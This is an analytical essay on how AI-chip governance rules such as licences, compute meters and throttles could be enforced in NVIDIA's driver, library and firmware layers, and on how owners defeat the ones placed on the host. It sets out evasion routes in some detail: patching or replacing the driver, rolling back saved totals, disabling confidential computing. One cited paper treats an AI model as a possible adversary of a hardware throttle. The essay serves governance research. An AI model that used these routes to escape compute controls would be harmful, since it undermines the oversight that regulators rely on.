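# GPU Drivers and Compute Libraries as Weak Points for Enforcing Rules on AI Chips

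## The software between a program and a GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same design suits the matrix arithmetic inside neural networks, and companies now train and run AI models on data centres full of them. A GPU depends on a host, a server with its own processor and operating system, whose software prepares the work that the GPU carries out. The two main parts of that software are a driver, which operates the GPU, and compute libraries, which are collections of ready-made GPU routines for mathematical work. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, supplies both for its own GPUs. Its programming platform, CUDA, consists of a language, a compiler, the libraries and part of the driver.

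Governments and chip makers sometimes want a say in what happens to an AI chip after it is sold. A chip rule is any condition on the use of an AI chip that someone other than its owner wants enforced. The owner here is whoever has administrator rights on the host computer and physical possession of the chip.

One example of a chip rule is a usage licence, which lets the chip work only while a valid permission is in force. A compute meter counts the work that a chip does, so that someone can report it or stop it at a limit. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), combines a licence and a meter in what it calls offline licensing. The chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, and slows down or turns off when the licence runs out. A performance cap keeps some property of the chip below a set level. The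 CNAS version limits fast communication to a certain number of chips, so that a buyer cannot join them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. The fourth example is a location report, for which the CNAS design has servers at known places exchange a short message with the chip. The delay gives a maximum distance between the chip and each server.

A vendor could build such a rule into the chip or put it in the driver or a library. Using software is much quicker, since a driver update can reach customers in weeks, while a new chip takes years to design. But the chip's owner controls most, though not all, of that software. Following one calculation down through the layers is the easiest way to see which parts the owner controls.

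### One multiplication, from PyTorch to silicon

In PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for AI, one line of Python can multiply two square matrices of 4,096 rows each. The multiplication requires about 137 billion arithmetic operations (2 × 4,096³, counting a multiplication and an addition for each term of each sum), but the line does not specify how a GPU should perform them.

PyTorch does little itself. It checks that both matrices are in GPU memory and passes the job to a compute library. The default is NVIDIA's cuBLAS, but the user can choose a different library in a setting. Anyone can read PyTorch's code or run an edited copy, and an ordinary server doesn't check the code for a signature.

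cuBLAS contains many implementations of matrix multiplication, because the fastest one depends on the shapes of the matrices and the number format. According to NVIDIA, a recommender system inside the library, trained on timings from a large number of problems, selects an implementation at run time together with its launch parameters. The library then passes on a compiled routine, those parameters and the memory addresses of the matrices. NVIDIA writes cuBLAS and distributes it without source code. An owner who dislikes it can install something else.

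NVIDIA's engineers compiled the routine long before the program ran. Programmers usually write GPU code in a language such as C++. A compiler translates it into PTX, NVIDIA's documented intermediate code for an idealised GPU, and then into the machine instructions of a particular GPU generation. A library file can contain both PTX and machine instructions, according to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*. If the file has machine instructions that fit the server's GPU, the driver loads them. If the only compatible code is PTX, a compiler inside the driver translates it into machine instructions at run time. This lets an application from 2018 run on a GPU from 2025, an example from NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*.

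NVIDIA documents PTX, so other organisations can write compilers that produce it, as OpenAI did with Triton. NVIDIA promises compatibility only for machine code built with its own tools, but this only limits what NVIDIA supports. Its platform guide describes no signature check that would stop the chip from running code built with other tools.

Next comes the user-mode driver, the part of the driver that loads into each running program. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced what it does with a request. It writes commands in the GPU's own format into a buffer, which on their test server lay in the host's memory. It adds an entry to a ring-shaped queue, giving the address and length of the new commands. Then it writes a channel number to a register on the GPU that engineers call the doorbell, and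 the GPU fetches the commands. (A channel is a program's line to the GPU: a queue, plus the memory and engine state that go with it.)

NVIDIA keeps the source code of the user-mode driver closed, which makes the file hard to understand but does not stop users from replacing it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) loaded their own modified libraries to observe the closed parts of the stack running on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs.

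For an ordinary launch, the user-mode driver writes to the doorbell directly. It bypasses the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, because going through the operating system would slow every submission. The kernel module acts earlier, when a program sets up its connection to the GPU. It creates the channels, assigns them to groups that take turns on the hardware, and maps the necessary memory, including the doorbell, into the program's address space.

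A rule in the kernel module could therefore refuse a program a channel, but it could not meter the multiplications the program later submits, because those bypass the module. Counting doorbell writes would not help much either, because the same GPU work can take different numbers of them. When Yan and colleagues launched a prepared sequence of 2,000 GPU routines with CUDA 13.0, the whole sequence took one doorbell write and 2,216 bytes of commands. With the older CUDA 11.8, the same sequence took several doorbell writes and 45,476 bytes.

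NVIDIA also writes the kernel module. It has published source code for the module since 2022 but keeps CUDA's user-mode parts closed. For Blackwell and later GPUs, NVIDIA supports only the published version, which owners can compile themselves using instructions in NVIDIA's driver manual.

Device firmware is software that runs on small processors inside the GPU. The most important of these processors here is the GPU System Processor (GSP), which NVIDIA introduced with its Turing generation. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, it takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the host. Gu and colleagues describe the GSP as the GPU's control plane and report that it communicates only with the kernel module, which sends it requests to run particular functions. On that account, the GSP, like the kernel module, helps set up the multiplication but does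 not handle each launch.

The firmware files sit on the host's disk as part of the driver package, so the owner can delete or replace them. But the GPU itself, not the host, verifies the firmware and starts only images signed by NVIDIA, a process called secure boot. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, this process begins in a dedicated security processor, which starts from read-only memory inside the GPU at power-on. The host's driver sends it the address and signature of a first firmware image. The security processor verifies and starts that image, which then verifies and loads the GSP's main firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. Ampere GPUs need more stages, and the driver does more work between them, but the first check still runs from read-only memory on the chip, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst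 Logic Controller)*.

*VUDA* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the last stage, in which the GPU does the arithmetic. When the channel's turn comes, circuits at the front of the GPU fetch and decode the waiting commands, and a work distributor assigns blocks of the computation to the streaming multiprocessors, the units that execute machine instructions. If the routine cuts the 4,096-by-4,096 result into tiles of 128 by 128, with one block per tile, the distributor has 1,024 blocks to assign. After the last block finishes, the GPU writes an agreed value to an agreed memory address, which host software checks to see that the result is ready.

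At this level, the work consists of instructions, dimensions and addresses, which don't record whether the matrices belong to a language model or a weather forecast. Enforcing a chip rule that depends on a computation's purpose would therefore require either inferring the purpose from patterns in the work or getting it from the upper layers, where the owner can change what the software reports.

### Whose keys count

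The kernel module and the firmware can both carry digital signatures, but the two signatures do not necessarily give the same protection. A digital signature lets a computer verify that a file came from the holder of a particular private key and has not changed since it was signed. Whoever keeps the list of accepted keys decides whose signatures count.

On a Linux server, the owner controls the list of keys used to verify kernel modules. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility* says that signing makes it harder to load a malicious module. Whoever builds the kernel chooses the keys, and by default the build process generates a new pair. Enforcement is optional. In the permissive setting, the system still loads an unsigned module but marks itself as tainted. In the strict setting, it loads only modules whose signatures match a key it already holds, so it rejects a module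 with NVIDIA's genuine signature if NVIDIA's key is not on the owner's list.

NVIDIA assumes in its instructions that the owner has authority over the machine. In an older driver manual, it tells owners that they may sign the module with their own key, run a kernel that does not require signatures, or turn off Secure Boot. It also says there that anyone with physical access to a computer should be able to delete its Secure Boot keys and install new ones. More recently, NVIDIA and the Linux distributor Red Hat have offered pre-signed packages, along with templates for owners who maintain modules for custom kernels. None of this is a flaw, since an administrator has to be able to repair and modify the machine.

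Microsoft makes the same assumption about Windows. In its criteria for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix, it states that "Administrator-to-kernel is not a security boundary". Administrators control a device's security and can disable its security features, so Microsoft counts them among the parties the system has to trust.

Signing can restrict what a device's owner can run when the maker holds the keys in hardware. CNAS cites the iPhone as a working example of a rule in hardware, since its owner cannot install unauthorised applications. The firmware inside an NVIDIA GPU is restricted in the same way, but the driver runs under the host server's operating system, which usually is not.

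### The intruder and the owner

Most computer security concerns an intruder on someone else's server, such as a thief with a stolen password or malware designed to hide inside the operating system. Against such an intruder, the server's owner and the chip vendor are on the same side. The owner makes the intruder's job harder by turning on module signing, guarding the keys and installing updates.

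An owner who wants to escape a chip rule already has the administrator's password and the signing keys. They can take as long as they like, keep the server off the internet and open the case. The party that wants the rule enforced may be a vendor or a government on another continent, with no access to the machine. Module signing does not stop such an owner, because the owner controls the signing process.

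NVIDIA's confidential computing feature, which encrypts a customer's data on its way to a rented GPU, comes closer to defending against this second adversary. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the host's operating system and boot firmware and may tamper with traffic between processor and GPU. The model excludes physical attacks that open the chip package. It also excludes denial of service, so whoever controls the host can always cut the customer off. With this feature, a cloud customer runs the driver inside an encrypted virtual machine and has every reason to keep it intact, whereas an owner subject to a chip rule runs the same driver and may want to alter it.

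Vendors have long had commercial motives for restricting what customers do with their products, and export controls gave governments a motive too. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. These controls apply at sale or shipment, and CNAS found in December 2024 that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held the chips afterwards. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Such a buyer owns the hardware, has the administrator's password and is well funded. CNAS warns that makers of commercial hardware protections do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and a rule in the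 driver would be much easier for such a buyer to defeat.

The table lists the software layers for an NVIDIA GPU in an ordinary Linux server. The owner controls the layers down to and including the kernel module, and NVIDIA controls those from the device firmware down.

| Layer | What it passes on | Who writes it | Who has the source | Who can replace it | Signature checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
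| PyTorch | A call to a compute library | PyTorch's contributors | Anyone | The owner | None |
| Compute library (cuBLAS) | A compiled routine, as PTX or machine instructions, with launch parameters | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | The owner | None |
| User-mode driver | Queued commands and a doorbell write | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | The owner | None |
| Kernel module | Channels and memory mappings, before the launch | NVIDIA | Anyone, since 2022 | The owner | Optional, against keys that the owner chooses |
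| Device firmware (GSP) | Hardware set-up, before the launch | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's, inside the chip |
| Silicon | Results in memory | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Nobody, after manufacture | None; its read-only memory starts the firmware check |

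## The security argument against rules on the owner's server

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It feared what its advisers called a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes programs to defeat the controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a defence called a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough to test completely.

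Tamper-proof means that nobody can alter the check, whether by programming or by hand. "Always invoked" is Anderson's phrase for a check that runs every time, so that no program can bypass it. Anderson argues that any program that does skip the check, even the operating system, becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself meet the other two requirements.

The mechanism has to be small because someone has to verify that it works in every case, and trying to break in can't verify that. Tiger teams attacked systems to test them, but if a team found no flaws, the system's security would still be unknown. Anderson knew of no team that had failed to find a flaw.

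Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without this restriction, even when acting for a user. The operating system was also too large for anyone to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

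A chip rule is a harder case than the Air Force's because the adversary administers the computer and controls physical access to it. Anderson assumed adequate physical security around the Air Force's computer, and the people who administered it were on the Air Force's side.

### A meter in four places

Suppose a meter must stop a chip after 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is about 7.3 billion multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, or about 11.6 days of work for a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The meter has to count the operations, keep the total where the owner cannot reduce it, and stop the chip at the limit.

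Operations are easiest to count in a compute library. cuBLAS, for example, receives the dimensions of the matrices it multiplies, so a meter there could calculate the number of operations in each call and refuse further calls once the total reaches the limit. But the owner can change the library, and programs can avoid it by calling another one or including their own compiled routines. The meter also fails the size requirement, because a library shares memory with the program that loaded it, so anyone who wanted to verify the meter would have to verify every program that uses it.

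Moving the meter from the compute library to the user-mode driver would measure more work, because CUDA programs go through this driver whichever library they use. But the count would be less accurate, because the driver receives compiled routines and launch parameters, and two routines with identical parameters can perform very different numbers of operations. The driver also loads into the program's memory, so it is no safer from tampering and no easier to verify than the library.

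Programs can also send work to the GPU without going through CUDA. To measure data transfers without the driver's overhead, Yan and colleagues bypassed CUDA and wrote their own commands for the GPU's copy engines. Those commands only moved data, but computing work reaches the GPU through the same kind of queue and the same doorbell.

The kernel module is the first placement with real protection, because the processor stops ordinary programs from writing to the operating system's memory. On a university server where only the staff have the administrator's password, a meter in the module could withstand tampering by students. The university could still remove the meter by compiling NVIDIA's published source without it and loading the result.

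A meter in the module would also miss most of the work, because ordinary launches bypass it. NVIDIA could change that, but launches would be somewhat slower. Yan and colleagues modified the published module so that every doorbell write passed through the kernel before it reached the GPU. Their change shows that a module can observe every submission, and also that people with administrator rights can rewrite the module. Verifying the meter would mean verifying the whole Linux kernel, which is far larger than GCOS III, because all kernel code runs with the same privileges.

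Device firmware is different, because the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A meter in firmware also needs rollback protection, a one-way version counter that stops the device from loading an older signed version without the meter. The device must keep the meter's total in storage that survives a restart and that the host cannot overwrite.

Although the firmware does not handle each launch, it could still enforce a limit if circuits near the arithmetic units did the counting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, instructions and memory accesses. Firmware could read such counters at intervals and stop the chip at the limit, whichever driver had submitted the work. Ansari still considers a meter built on today's counters the weakest of three published designs against a determined adversary. These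 counters were made for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces.

Size is still a problem on the GSP. Its firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on the channel between it and the kernel module. A mistake in handling any of them might let the host interfere with a meter. A much smaller mechanism could make the decisions instead. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of separate security blocks spread through the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, according to Ansari.

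### How rules on the host fail

Two of the three general ways an owner can defeat a rule on the host are to alter the code that enforces it, so that the meter still runs but never reaches its limit, and to replace that code with a library, driver or module that does the same job without a meter. Anderson described both in 1972, when an attacker first had to find a flaw that gave control of the operating system, which the owner of a server already has.

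The third way is to leave the vendor's code intact and give it false inputs. A program on the host gets its files, the time and the GPU's replies through the operating system. If a meter saves its total to disk, restoring an older copy of the disk restores an older total. A meter that counts hours depends on a clock that the administrator can set. A location report has the same weakness if it relies on an address that the host supplies.

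Signature checks that the owner cannot override would prevent the owner from altering or replacing the code. They don't help with false inputs, because a signature covers the code and not the data it reads. The inputs need separate protection. For example, the chip could sign a count with a key held inside it.

Some hardware designers therefore treat the host as hostile. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose circuits that slow an AI chip by restricting its on-chip memory. Their adversary is an AI model, a person or both, with broad access to the host's software and possibly physical access to the chip. They assume only that the adversary cannot change the circuits, and they give the throttle no interface that software can reach.

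### A chip that works only with a signed driver

Defenders of driver rules can reply that the chip should stop working if its owner alters or replaces the driver. An early proposal on an online forum suggested hardware authentication, so that only signed drivers could run, and a periodic "green light" from a regulator, without which the chip would disable itself.

A GPU can verify its firmware because it loads and runs the firmware itself, but the driver runs on the host's processor. The host could therefore send the GPU a genuine signed driver to check and then run a different one. The GPU could require proof that the driver holds a secret key, but on an ordinary server the owner could read that key from memory. In both cases, the GPU receives only messages, and the owner can produce the same messages with other software.

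The GPU can reliably check a message that the owner cannot produce, such as a licence that a regulator has signed with a private key that never enters the server. The licence would name the chip and state how much work it may do. It would also need to include a fresh random number from the chip, since otherwise the owner could reuse one licence indefinitely. It would not matter which driver delivered the licence, because the chip itself would check it.

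The host part is still worth having. It can fetch licences, warn the owner before one runs out, and keep records that a chip could not easily produce, such as which customer ran which program. It also prevents accidental violations and makes deliberate ones harder to excuse, because somebody had to modify or remove software to commit them. The forum proposal depended heavily on this last benefit. Its author conceded that the scheme would not stop an extremely capable adversary who had the hardware, and aimed it mainly at large companies in countries where such companies mostly obey the law. A driver rule backed by audits may be enough for those companies, but it would do little about a buyer who smuggled the chips.

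### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a stronger reply because it can protect software running on the host's own processor. Server processors with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) can run a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the processor encrypts with keys the host never holds.

Before the virtual machine's operating system starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the machine's software. According to *C8s* (2026), the fingerprint covers the firmware, kernel, initial file system and programs. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed report is called an attestation, and a remote party can check whether its fingerprint matches that of approved software. On a GPU server, the remote party checks the processor's report together with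 one from the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Suppose a regulator approves a virtual machine that contains the driver, the libraries and the meter, and the owner has no administrator rights on it. The owner can submit work but cannot alter or replace the meter without changing the fingerprint. The owner is then again in the position of Anderson's malicious user, who works on a system that someone else administers. The approved kernel module could also send every submission through the meter. The design would still fail the size requirement, because the protected software would include a whole Linux kernel and NVIDIA's driver.

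But the owner doesn't have to use that virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains how a cluster's administrator can turn confidential computing on or off for each server, and NVIDIA describes the H100's standard operation as having it off. An owner who dislikes the meter can turn confidential computing off and load an ordinary driver.

The checks also run the wrong way for a chip rule, which would need the GPU to verify the virtual machine. In the process that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, software inside the virtual machine requests the GPU's report and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA. The user can then mark the GPU as ready. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the driver accepts no work until then, although a user can set the mark by hand. Gu and colleagues describe no step in which the GPU verifies the virtual machine.

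That is reasonable for the customers NVIDIA had in mind. A hospital that rents GPUs can withhold the key to its patient records until it has seen the right attestation, so the cloud company has to run the right software to get the business. A host rule is binding only when the remote party can withhold something the host's owner needs, and a chip owner who already has the data and the models needs nothing from a regulator.

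Controlling the key to an encrypted model would restrict the use of that model but leave the chip free to run others. To restrict the chip itself, its firmware would have to refuse work without a licence, and the regulator would have to issue licences only to virtual machines with an approved fingerprint. The chip would again make the deciding check, but the host software would do more than in the signed-driver scheme because it could apply rules too complicated for a small circuit, such as which customers may run which jobs.

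Such a scheme would place demands on both processors. The host processor must support TDX or SEV and have up-to-date security fixes. Gu and colleagues list recent flaws in both vendors' technologies. They also warn that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU.

The GPU must also support the feature, as NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations do. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs serve one virtual machine with encrypted links between them. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. Ansari calls scale the central limitation of protected execution for governance, citing earlier sources that reported it did not yet work across several GPUs. The eight-GPU modes partly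 answer this objection. A training run on thousands of chips would still involve many virtual machines, and a limit on the whole run would require a way to add up their counts.

In the full confidential mode, NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A meter inside the virtual machine would so have to estimate operations from the commands it passes on, unless NVIDIA provided a protected count. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that a compute budget must use a unit the hardware can meter, such as operations or running time, because attestation can verify only measured quantities.

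The slowdown is probably too small to decide the matter. When NVIDIA ran Qwen 3.5, a large language model, on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, turning the feature on reduced the number of tokens each GPU produced per second by 1.0% to 7.5%.

Physical security is a bigger problem. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection only against basic physical attacks, such as a device that taps the connection between processor and GPU. That may be enough for a cloud company whose technicians work in a guarded building, but a chip's owner can take a server to a laboratory and keep it there for months. If the owner extracted a processor's signing key, they could produce valid-looking reports for software that never ran.

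The owner can also stop the protected software from running or communicating at any time. This is harmless if the chip halts when its licence runs out, because the owner only stops their own work. It is a bigger problem for usage and location reports, because a regulator who receives no report cannot tell evasion from a broken network connection. The rule therefore has to set some consequence for missing reports.

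### The same problem in digital rights management

Film and music companies faced the problem of an untrusted owner long before it arose for AI chips. Digital rights management (DRM) restricts what customers can do with a film or song on their own equipment. To play a film, the equipment must decrypt it, so the key and the decrypted film both end up in a machine that the customer controls. NVIDIA's confidential computing partly grew out of work on this problem. The company's GPUs already had a protected area of memory for decrypted films, and its engineers began by asking whether a similar approach could protect computation.

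In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers examined the prospects for DRM. The paper, which was attracting attention by late 2002, covers how people share digital content, from peer-to-peer networks to emailing keys and passwords. *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), summarises the argument. Nobody can stop file sharing among people who want to share, and one unprotected copy is enough to supply everyone else. Copy protection therefore has to be perfect, and there is little hope of achieving that. The post calls this "break once, infringe anywhere".

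A rule in a driver has the same weakness. Once one person removes a meter, others can copy the modified driver to any number of servers at almost no cost, without understanding how the change works.

A rule inside the chip can do better than DRM because nobody can copy a chip's computing capacity and send it to a friend as a file, as they can with a film. If each chip checks its own licences with its own key, extracting the key from one chip frees only that chip. Rohlf (2024), who finds hardware governance of AI "conceptually very similar" to DRM, argues that the main test of a design should be whether the resources needed for an attack grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. A design would fail this test if every chip's firmware had the same programming error, since a single attack would then work on all of them.

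Rohlf also expects attackers to try harder than they do against consumer devices. The iPhone's security processor has largely held up in recent years, but a government that wants a large AI cluster has more to gain from defeating a chip rule than anyone has from unlocking a phone. It can also buy many chips and destroy some of them while working out how to attack the rest.

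## Published driver code and independently written drivers

An owner who wants to remove a meter from the kernel module still needs the rest of the module to work. Until 2022, NVIDIA distributed the core of its module for servers and desktops only as compiled code. It also scrambled the names inside the file, which threedots.ovh, a technical website that compared NVIDIA's drivers, describes as an attempt to hinder reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). NVIDIA has since published the source, and outsiders have written several drivers of their own.

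### The release of May 2022

NVIDIA published the module's source code on 11 May 2022, with release 515 of its Linux driver, under a choice of two licences. The MIT licence lets anyone change the code and pass it on, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which also covers the Linux kernel, requires people who distribute a modified version to supply its source too. An owner who removes part of the module and shares the result under either licence does not infringe NVIDIA's copyright. A vendor that put a chip rule in this module therefore could not use copyright to suppress copies without the rule.

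NVIDIA published source code only for the kernel modules. It kept the user-mode driver closed, including the parts that serve CUDA and the graphics interfaces OpenGL and Vulkan. The published modules also use the same compiled GSP firmware as the closed ones. These parts must all come from the same driver release, so an owner cannot combine a module built from one release's source with the user-mode driver of another. This is only a small obstacle to someone removing a rule, because NVIDIA publishes new source with every release. The owner could also keep using a complete older release, unless the GPU had rollback protection and refused the older firmware.

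At first, NVIDIA considered its published driver code ready for production on its Turing and Ampere data-centre GPUs, which are used for AI, but only of alpha quality on its GeForce gaming and workstation cards. According to NVIDIA's driver manual, the early version lacked some display features, power management and support for dividing a GPU among virtual machines.

### What moved into the firmware

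The published modules do not work with GPUs older than Turing, which NVIDIA introduced in 2018. According to the manual, this is because the modules depend on the GSP, which earlier GPUs do not have.

Besides passing calculations to a GPU, software has to start up the chip's memory and engines, set clock speeds, monitor temperature and manage power. In the older design, the kernel module handled these tasks on the host's processor. In the newer one, the GSP does much of this work at the module's request, while the module keeps the jobs that need the operating system, such as mapping memory into a program. NVIDIA says this can improve performance because the GSP can access the GPU's internals with less delay.

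NVIDIA began introducing this design about a year before it published any source code. By release 550, its list of GPUs that used the GSP by default included the data-centre T4, A100 and H100. It also included the A800 and H800, the versions NVIDIA made for China to comply with the 2022 American export controls.

It is hard to measure from outside how much of the driver moved from the host to the GPU. threedots.ovh found that in release 515 the core of the closed module took up 44 MB, the compiled core of the open one 6.3 MB, and the GSP firmware 39 MB. The difference of about 38 MB between the two modules isn't all code that moved, because the closed file also contained code for GPUs without a GSP and firmware for other small processors on the chip. Most of the GSP file is data, and the section that holds its main program's instructions is about 9.7 MB.

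The 9.7 MB code section of the GSP firmware has room for at least 2.4 million RISC-V instructions, which take up four bytes each, or two in compressed form. GCOS III, the operating system that Anderson considered too large to verify, had at most 300,000 instructions. Code enforcing a rule in the GSP firmware would run on the same processor as all the firmware's other code.

For some years an owner could also avoid the GSP firmware. NVIDIA's manual for release 550 documents a setting that stops the driver from using it, which leaves the work on the host. A rule in the firmware would have had no effect on that GPU. The open modules lack this option because they contain only the code that works through the GSP.

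### From option to requirement

NVIDIA announced in July 2024 that the open modules would become its default. Armstrong (2024), in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, reported that they now ran applications at least as fast as the closed ones. From release 560, NVIDIA's installers would select the open modules on any server whose GPUs all supported them, although users could still choose the closed ones. However, the new Blackwell GPUs and Grace Hopper, which combines an NVIDIA CPU with a Hopper GPU, worked only with the open modules. NVIDIA's *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule* had warned that some future GPUs might require them.

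At the same time, NVIDIA was ending support for GPUs without a GSP. It named release 580 as the last to support the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. When release 590 appeared, the Arch Linux distribution replaced the closed modules in its main packages with the open ones, according to its *NVIDIA 590 driver drops Pascal and lower support*. Every GPU that these newer releases support has a GSP.

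| GPU generation | Has a GSP | Closed kernel module | Open kernel module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta | No | Up to release 580 | Never |
| Turing, Ampere, Ada, Hopper | Yes | Available, except on Grace Hopper | The default |
| Blackwell and later | Yes | Not available | The only kind |

An owner can therefore rebuild the kernel module most easily for NVIDIA's newest chips. On those chips, unlike on older ones, NVIDIA's own driver also requires the signed GSP firmware.

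NVIDIA also supports confidential computing only with the open modules. The protection depends on encryption and attestation, so the module's code does not need to be secret, and publishing the source lets customers see what the module does. Publication does not help enforce a chip rule in the same way, because the person reading the source may want to remove the rule.

### Two readings of the release

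NVIDIA arguably gave up the host layer as a place to enforce rules when it published the source code of its kernel module in 2022. Anyone can now find a check in that code, delete it and compile the rest. If NVIDIA added a usage meter to the next release, a competent programmer could compare the new source with the old and see what had changed.

This is right about the module but overstates how much power the owner gained. Server owners could already decide which modules their systems loaded, and outsiders had been writing a replacement for NVIDIA's module for more than fifteen years. Publication mainly made that work easier. The owner still depends on NVIDIA, because a rebuilt module needs the closed user-mode driver to run CUDA and the firmware to do anything at all.

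According to threedots.ovh, having the GSP do much of the driver's work lets NVIDIA keep that code proprietary without running it in the Linux kernel. An owner can read the request that the kernel module sends to the GSP, but not the source of the function that carries it out. Even an owner who worked out how that function operates could not load an altered version.

That account is right about clocks, power and temperature, which the firmware now manages. NVIDIA's stated reason for moving the code was performance, so inferring that it meant to restrict owners would go too far. The account also overstates how much the firmware controls, since ordinary launches do not pass through the GSP.

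The two readings don't conflict, because one is about the host and the other about the device. For someone designing a chip rule, the more useful fact may be that the signed firmware already controls clock speeds, which the owner values. It could therefore carry out the slowdown in CNAS's offline licence without relying on the kernel module. NVIDIA's GPUs have in effect already been through a long, unplanned trial of this.

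### Nouveau and the clock-speed years

Nouveau is an open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs that volunteers began in the mid-2000s. It has been part of the Linux kernel since 2010, and the Linux company Red Hat later employed some of its main developers. NVIDIA gave Nouveau's developers little documentation, so they learned how the hardware worked largely by recording what NVIDIA's closed driver wrote to it, changing one thing at a time and comparing the results.

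Clock speeds were a particularly hard part of this. A GPU typically starts at a low speed, and its driver raises the speed when there is work to do. *REclock* (2014), a talk at a conference of Linux graphics developers, describes how the reverse engineering began. A GPU's clocks form a tree, in which circuits derive one clock from another, so the developers first had to map the tree. They used cycle counters to measure each clock's speed and see what happened when they changed a setting.

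Nouveau could change clock speeds on some GPUs. *Nouveau Reclocking Guide*, an online guide by the user polhdez, lists part of an early generation called Tesla, all of Kepler, and the first Maxwell chips. In the guide's example, the low setting runs the core at 405 MHz and the memory at 810 MHz, and the high setting runs them at up to 954 MHz and 1,600 MHz. After raising the clocks on a cheap GT 710 card, polhdez got roughly 80% of the performance of NVIDIA's driver. That is one person's estimate for one card, but it gives an idea of what reverse engineering could achieve when nothing on the chip prevented it.

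The list stops in the middle of the Maxwell generation. The GTX 900 series, which NVIDIA introduced in September 2014, used a second version of Maxwell that required NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the PMU, a small processor that handles power management. NVIDIA had not given Nouveau a signed copy. The developer Karol Herbst wrote code that could change the clocks anyway, but according to Phoronix's *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst*, the lack of signed firmware made the code suitable only for laptops, cards without fans and cards whose fans the user controlled another way. On an ordinary desktop card, raising the clock was of little use without a safe way to manage the cooling.

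When NVIDIA published its kernel modules in 2022, it said that Nouveau could use the same GSP firmware to manage clocks and temperature. Ben Skeggs, Nouveau's longtime maintainer at Red Hat, posted the necessary changes in September 2023. Linux's maintainers accepted them for version 6.7, with support for Turing and later GPUs (Phoronix, *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7*). That version was due on 7 January 2024 (Larabel, 2024, *Nouveau Receives Last Minute GSP Fixes For Linux 6.7*).

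NVIDIA supplied 62 MB of GSP firmware for three generations of GeForce cards. AMD, whose Linux driver is open source, needed about 80 MB of firmware for all its GPUs from the previous decade and more. Nouveau could run on RTX 20 and RTX 30 cards without the GSP firmware, but needed it to raise clock speeds. On RTX 40 cards, Nouveau could not run without the firmware, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

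The GSP firmware did not help owners of older cards. When someone asked in a forum discussion of Phoronix's *Red Hat Experimenting With "NVK" Nouveau Open-Source Vulkan Driver* whether the firmware would leave Maxwell, Pascal and Volta as they were, Herbst replied that this was "sadly correct".

This comes close to a natural experiment. The same community, using similar methods, could control the clocks of the first generation of Maxwell chips but not, in any generally useful way, those of the second generation. Nearly ten years later, clock control became available on Turing and newer GPUs when they got firmware that Nouveau could use, but not on Pascal and Volta, which got none. The signature requirement held until NVIDIA provided signed files, a pattern that is hard to explain by a lack of skill or interest among the developers.

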